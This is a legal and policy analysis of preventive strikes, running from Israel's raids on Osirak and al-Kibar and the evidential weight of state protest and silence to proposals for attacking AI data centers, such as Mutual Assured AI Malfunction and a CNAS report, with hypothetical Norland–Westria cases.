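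The leaders recalled their opposition to the use of force against any state's territory, condemned "the Israeli attack against a Syrian facility" as a "flagrant violation" of the UN Charter, and welcomed Syria's cooperation with the IAEA. The Non-Aligned Movement's 2012 summit document repeats this passage almost word for word. By then the praise for Syria was out of date, since the IAEA Board had found the country in non-compliance fourteen months earlier.

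The paragraph does not mention a reactor or self-defense. Elsewhere in the 2012 document, the leaders called any attack on a peaceful nuclear facility, even one under construction, a grave violation of international law, but they did not apply this to al-Kibar. They objected to the raid under the Charter's general ban on force, so their objection did not depend on what Syria had been building.

Conclusion 12 of the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* provides that a conference resolution cannot create a rule of custom by itself, but can be evidence of what governments think the law is. A resolution carries less weight if the conference has a limited membership, and lawyers must allow for political motives. The outdated praise for Syria suggests that nobody examined the paragraph closely in 2012. Still, the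 leaders explicitly called the raid illegal, and the Commission counts such protests among the clearest evidence of a legal view. Iran's influence as host cannot fully explain the condemnation, because the 2009 summit took place in Egypt, which had said nothing in 2007.

The movement had 118 members in 2009, about 60 percent of the UN's members. That defeats the claim that other states had accepted a new right, since the Commission requires broad and representative acceptance with "no or little objection". It also undermines part of Heller's argument, because he attributed the movement's silence to the absence of an Israeli legal claim, but the movement had spoken out nine years before he wrote.

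Magi suggests that a protest two years after the raid may have come too late to affect custom. But the Commission allows states a reasonable time to react, and most governments learned about the reactor only in April 2008. The protest came fifteen months later, which is not long for leaders who meet at summits every three years.

### Silence about the use of force

Magi would give silence very little weight even if nobody had protested. Each state owes the duty not to use force to all the others, so any government may object to a breach, but none has to. A government directly affected by a practice has good reason to object, so its silence can count against it. In the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case (1962), Thailand lost a temple to Cambodia partly because it had failed for decades to object to a map. But a distant government may stay quiet about an air strike because it wants a trade deal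 or does not care. Magi calls such silence "enigmatic" and would not use it as evidence for or against a new rule.

Several governments had similar worries while the Commission was drafting its conclusions. The Czech Republic and New Zealand pointed out that states may stay silent for political or diplomatic reasons, or because an action does not directly affect them. A 2019 Harvard study by Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, cited by Magi, found that it is harder to give silence a legal meaning in the law on the use of force than in other areas. Magi contrasts Starski, who rejected treating mere silence as acquiescence in the campaign against the Islamic State in Syria, with Ruys and Ferro, who took a different view.

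Her caution is justified. Since 2010 Israel has reportedly killed a series of Iranian nuclear scientists, and Magi knows of no official protest except Iran's. If silence alone amounted to acceptance, governments would by now have accepted a right to assassinate scientists.

Even a state that openly supports a strike may not be saying that it was lawful. Magi cites a survey of how 133 states reacted when the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites in April 2018. Many supported the strikes without giving a legal reason, and only a few clearly called them lawful. Similarly, the American official who said in 2008 that "we understand the Israeli action" did not say that international law permitted it.

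Chachko predicted that scholars and politicians would take the change in reaction from 1981 to 2007 into account in later debates. The war of June 2025 was an obvious occasion to do so, but the attackers did not rely on al-Kibar in their main public justifications. Neither Milanovic nor Terry Gill concluded that year that states had gained a right to strike distant threats.

### A changed rule or an unenforced one

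In the *Nicaragua* case the judges also said that acts contrary to a rule should generally be treated as breaches, "not as indications of the recognition of a new rule". The International Law Commission repeats this passage in its commentary, along with the judges' point that a state confirms a rule when it defends itself by citing an exception within it. Israel cited the exception for self-defense in 1981, and Israel and the United States cited it in 2025. They were trying to widen the exception, which they could do only if other governments agreed.

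A legal right would also have to be available to states other than Israel. If the silence over al-Kibar had created a right to destroy an enemy's uninspected reactor, Syria could have claimed the same right against Israel's reactor at Dimona. Ireland's ambassador raised much the same problem in 1981, when he asked whether Iraq could bomb Israel. The governments that tolerated the 2007 raid very probably would not have accepted a Syrian attack on Dimona. They could tolerate a single attack without accepting a rule that other states might use.

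The ban on preventive strikes therefore went unenforced in 2007 but did not change. Countries attacked later could still appeal to it, as Iran did in 2025 when it cited Resolution 487. But a government deciding whether to bomb a reactor will care about the likely penalty as well as the law, and al-Kibar showed that the penalty could be close to nothing.

Milanovic noted in 2012 that new custom often begins as a breach of the old, and that later events could give al-Kibar a different meaning. The attackers made public legal claims for their strikes in 2025 and 2026, so even on Heller's strict view the circumstances called for a response. Britain and France's refusal to condemn those strikes is therefore better evidence of a shift in the law than their silence about al-Kibar. It is still far from general acceptance, because many Arab, Muslim and BRICS governments objected in 2025.

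## What the two strikes suggest about attacks on AI data centers

Companies train and run powerful AI systems in data centers, large buildings that may hold hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In 2023 the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a worldwide ban on training the most powerful systems and wrote that countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce it. More recent proposals come from people closer to government and concern a race between the United States and China.

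No government is known to have bombed another's AI project in peacetime. Israel's strikes on Osirak and al-Kibar are among the closest precedents because they were also meant to stop a technology before anyone could use it as a weapon.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. It predicts that if one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals would be at that state's mercy if it succeeded, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control of the system. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and argues that it already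 exists because sabotage is fairly easy.

The table lists their steps. The last column is an inference, except for Hendrycks and colleagues' own point that training runs are unpredictable, which gives saboteurs cover.

| Step | What a state might do | Could it hide its part? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages and learn what to target | Usually |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupt training data, or make chips fail more often | Often, since training runs go wrong anyway |
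| Overt cyberattack | Disable cooling systems or nearby power plants | Perhaps, though not the damage |
| Physical attack | Bomb data centers or their power plants | Hardly, against a state with good radar |
| Broader hostilities | Threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI | No |

They call physical attacks "likely unnecessary" and want states to improve their cyberattacks to avoid bombing. They also suggest building data centers far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, perhaps with AI inspectors that could check a site without revealing its secrets.

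The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other in reply to a nuclear attack. But a nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everybody can recognize, while under MAIM a state acts first, on its own judgment. A project can expect sabotage if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". Ireland's ambassador objected to much the same idea in the 1981 debate on Osirak.

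MAIM also depends on data centers staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the superpowers preserved their nuclear standoff by limiting missile defenses in a 1972 treaty, and they suggest that states formally agree not to fortify their data centers.

### The CNAS report and the replies to it

Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, raised the subject again in August 2026 in *Superpowers and AGI*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report's published summary assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists. One of its nine recommendations is that policymakers run an exercise to work out when and how Washington could block a Chinese AGI project. Another is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer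 the technology if China gets it first. Neither the summary nor the list of recommendations mentions military strikes.

According to press accounts, the body of the report does discuss attacks on data centers. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the statement that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and a passage suggesting that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The Chinese news site Guancha, in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), reported that the options include preventive strikes before China has AGI. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes Stokes as calling bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

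Stokes also said at an online event on 3 September that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), is therefore fair, as long as readers understand that he was asking for planning, not an attack.

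William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, warned that a strike could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He said bombing data centers because of how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness". Chinese state media likened the idea to terrorism, according to WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026). Guancha acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy, but said discussing such strikes in public was poisonous in itself.

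Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, made the most specific threat. The Taiwanese outlet i-Media described it in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026). Hu wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centers as a declaration of war and respond by striking American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets on the American mainland. He called nuclear weapons China's final card and said he wanted to deter a war.

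Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, but his reply exposes a weakness in MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues place bombing a data center below broader hostilities on an escalation ladder, while Hu places it at the top. The ladder limits a conflict only if both sides rank the steps the same way.

### Nuclear precedents and the law

Hendrycks and colleagues draw their precedents from nuclear history. They cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials who considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but neither attack took place. They also compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges without the use of bombs.

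Osirak is the obvious precedent for an air strike on a data center, since Israel carried out the raid successfully and defended it openly. The raid may show that a state can bomb a facility and escape serious punishment, but it does not show that the state had a right to do so. Anyone who cites it as a justification has to address Resolution 487, in which the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

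The legal case for bombing a data center looks even weaker than Israel's case in 1981. Israel could cite a known weapon that Iraq might build and use. According to CNAS's summary, AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would first have to apply it to particular tasks and might fail. If that is right, a long time could pass between a successful training run and any attack that used the system. A data center still training a system is at much the same stage as Westria's reactor in year four of the earlier example, and nobody may know what weapon, if any, the system would lead to.

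The fear that a rival might lose control of its AI does not fit self-defense well either, since an accident is not an armed attack by a state. A government might instead plead necessity, which can excuse breaking a rule to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. But the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility rule out this plea for breaches of the most basic rules of international law, which the Commission says include the ban on aggression.

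The lower steps raise fewer legal problems. International law does not generally forbid espionage, and a cyberattack that only spoils a training run may not amount to a use of force, though it could still violate the other state's sovereignty. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of an attack would give states leverage to demand inspections, but Article 2(4) of the Charter bans threats of force as well as force itself, so a state may not threaten a bombing that it could not lawfully carry out.

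### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

Iran has attacked data centers, but during a war. In early March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, according to the company. Another drone landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Banks and payment companies in the region lost service, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

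Iran's Fars news agency said the attack in Bahrain was meant to identify the role of such centers in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. If the translation is accurate, this is a poor legal justification, because the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military before attacking it. Iran had some grounds for suspicion, since Amazon is one of four companies that share a large Pentagon cloud computing contract, but the contract does not show that American forces were using those buildings.

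Under the usual legal definition, a building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber warfare by a group of international lawyers, applies this definition to computer infrastructure and concludes that military use makes it a military objective, even if most of its users are civilians. The attacker must still avoid excessive harm to civilians, and that harm could be considerable if hospitals and banks depend on the same machines.

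Cloud computing makes the test hard to apply because a company can move a customer's work between buildings in minutes. An attacker may not know which building the armed forces are using, or whether they will still be using it at the time of the strike. The United States also takes a wider view of lawful targets than most governments, and holds that economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort can be lawful. On that view, a data center that earns a great deal of money for a country at war might qualify, and American companies own many of the world's most valuable data centers.

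Most of the manual's experts thought that data is not a legal "object". If they are right, the rule against attacking civilian objects would protect a data center's chips but not its model weights, the numbers that a system learns in training. Data centers also lack the special protection that Article 56 gives nuclear power stations. MAIM's list of targets includes power plants, and a nuclear plant that supplies a data center would have that protection, at least against states that have joined the treaty.

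The reaction to the Amazon attacks is weak evidence of how governments would view a preventive strike. The Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on Arab states in Resolution 2817, but it was responding to a campaign that had also hit cities and ports. Iran was already fighting a war, and it was not trying to stop anyone from developing AI. The response to Iraq's wartime attacks on the Bushehr power station is similarly weak evidence of how the Council would respond to a peacetime raid.

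The attacks are better evidence about secrecy. When the drones hit, customers noticed at once and Amazon explained why.

### Would the conditions of 2007 hold?

The al-Kibar strike drew almost no protest, largely because Israel stayed silent, Syria hid what it had lost, and few governments wanted to help Assad. The answers below are inferences from the reactor cases, and nobody has yet tested them on an AI project.

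An attacker could refuse to claim a bombing, as Israel did in 2007, but silence worked then because Syria cooperated. China would very probably detect a large air raid and know who had sent it. Covert sabotage would reproduce the conditions of 2007 much better, because the victim might blame a faulty chip or a bug and never learn of the attack.

A state that relies on deterrence will find it harder to stay silent about its attacks, because it has to make the threat known in advance. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge. The Begin doctrine was a public threat of this kind, and it gave governments another reason to condemn the Osirak raid. But Israel later kept the doctrine while saying nothing for years about bombing al-Kibar, which shows that a state can threaten attacks publicly without acknowledging each one.

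Syria kept quiet about its reactor because it had broken its safeguards agreement. The owner of a commercial data center would have no such reason, and could not keep quiet anyway once its customers lost service. But a government might conceal an attack on a secret military project, either to hide the project or to avoid pressure to retaliate.

Such a project would be harder to hide than al-Kibar was, because it needs so much electricity. A data center with 300,000 chips, each using about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling, needs 420 megawatts, the output of a fair-sized power station. Nearly all of that power leaves the building as heat. Satellites could probably find the site, but they could not show what the chips were computing. Even with photographs from inside al-Kibar, President Bush was not sure enough of its purpose to bomb it. An American president considering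 a strike on a Chinese data center would find it even harder to be sure of the site's purpose.

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system a state may build, and no international agency inspects data centers. The nearest equivalent to the duty to declare a reactor is probably the European Union's requirement that companies notify the European Commission of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. That requirement applies to companies that offer their models in the EU, and does not stop a government from building what it likes. The leaders of the United States and China discussed AI in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for talks, according to CNAS, but such a channel would provide far less oversight than an inspection agency.

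Iraq's clean inspection record helped it in 1981, while Syria's breach made Syria hard to defend in 2008. A state that bombed a data center today could not say that the owner had broken an agreed limit on AI, because none exists. Yudkowsky's proposal would set one, but treaties do not bind outside countries without their consent. Even a clear breach would not make bombing lawful, because states may answer a breach with countermeasures such as suspending a trade agreement, but not with force.

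Israel also had a deadline in both cases, the loading of the reactor's fuel, after which a strike could release fallout. A data center has no comparable deadline, because it releases no fallout and an attack would be about as dangerous to the neighbors on the last day of a training run as on the first. But an attack would achieve less once training is over, because the owner can then copy the model's weights to other sites, where they would survive the bombing. An attacker could argue that it had to act before then, but its reason would be military convenience, whereas Israel could say it was sparing civilians in Baghdad.

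A government might also not know when to strike. Loading fuel into a reactor is a definite event, but CNAS warns that AGI's emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable", so a government expecting a breakthrough might strike years too early or a month too late.

China has nuclear weapons and is not isolated as Syria was. Assad did not retaliate in 2007, but a much stronger government might feel it had to respond to an attack on its own territory. As a permanent member of the Security Council, China could force a debate and submit a resolution, but the United States would veto it. If China bombed an American data center, the United States could submit a resolution and China would veto it. The Council would probably condemn neither attack, and this would be very little evidence of what other governments thought.

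Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a large American project in the desert would be easy to see by satellite and vulnerable to attack. The United States would certainly not respond to such an attack as mildly as Syria did to the raid on al-Kibar, and NATO's promise of collective defense covers North America. The easiest targets may be data centers that American companies have built in smaller countries without nuclear weapons. The Gulf states showed in March 2026 that such countries can still win a Security Council resolution, at least when the attacker is Iran.

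### One data center, two cases

Suppose Norland, Westria and forty other states have agreed not to use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train an AI system unless inspectors are present. Neither Norland nor Westria has nuclear weapons or a permanent seat on the Council. Westria secretly installs 300,000 chips in an old aluminum smelter, where a large power supply attracts little attention. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the site performs 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second, or about 10²⁵ a day, and will pass the limit after roughly 96 days.

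Norland obtains photographs from inside the smelter. On the night of the sixtieth day, its aircraft destroy the building, and Norland says nothing. Westria announces that Norland has violated its airspace and bombed an empty factory. It does not ask for a Council meeting, because other governments would want to know what was in the factory. The head of the inspectorate complains, as Mohamed ElBaradei did in 2008, that Norland should have shared its photographs before bombing. Most governments probably say little. Norland has still broken the ban on force, and the breach is clearer because Westria had not yet passed the limit.

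In the second case, there is no agreement. The chips belong to a Westrian company that advertises the data center on its website and rents space to hospitals, airlines and foreign banks. One customer is training a very large AI model, which Norland fears as much as it feared the secret one. Norland bombs the building on the same night.

This time, services fail in thirty countries before the fires are out. The company tells its investors about the attack. Two foreign engineers are among the dead. Westria calls for an emergency meeting the next morning. Norland can stay silent, though everybody knows what it did, or claim self-defense against a computer program that does not yet exist. The case resembles Osirak, except that no treaty covers Westria's data center, while Iraq's reactor was subject to one that Iraq might have been planning to break. A condemnation is likely unless one of Norland's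 allies has a veto.

The chips and the danger were the same in both cases, but Westria had a secret to protect in only one. Syria stayed quiet mainly because it had such a secret. If a government bombed a data center now, the target state would not have that reason to stay quiet, because no state has yet agreed to a limit of this kind.

### How much time a strike would buy

Hendrycks and colleagues say that sabotage could postpone superintelligence, but in their account of MAIM they do not say for how long. Their figures on construction give a rough idea of how long it takes to replace a building. They write that building a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a standard one, adding several years. If "several" means three, a standard one would take between nine and eighteen months. Elon Musk's company xAI says it was faster, building the first part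 of its Memphis data center, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

The chips in a data center matter more than the building. For a rough calculation, suppose that Westria's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and that Norland destroys half of it but leaves the factories that supply it intact. New chips keep arriving, and Westria is back to its old total in about seven months. A year after the strike, it has one and a half times its original stock instead of twice. Without the strike, it would have reached that level after about seven months, so it is about five months behind. If Norland destroys nine-tenths of the chips, Westria takes about eleven months to return to its old total.

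The real delay could be longer or shorter. China cannot freely buy the best American chips, so it might take much longer to replace its losses. But training methods keep improving. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard was halving about every eight months. At that rate, better methods alone would make up for the loss of half the chips in eight months. The delay would be shorter still if the weights of the most advanced model survived elsewhere, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it.

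Guancha reports that Epoch AI estimates the American lead over China in advanced models at a matter of months, so a five-month delay might still seem valuable. But a president would have to weigh that delay against the kind of war that Hartung and Hu describe. Israel took a smaller risk in 2007 and gained much more time, because Syria never rebuilt its reactor.

Iraq's response to the Osirak raid is the more worrying comparison. Saddam Hussein moved his nuclear effort into a secret program that inspectors missed for a decade. A state that lost a large data center could spread its remaining chips among many smaller sites, which would make training slower and less efficient but much harder to find. Rivals that knew where to look before the strike might then know very little about what the state was building.
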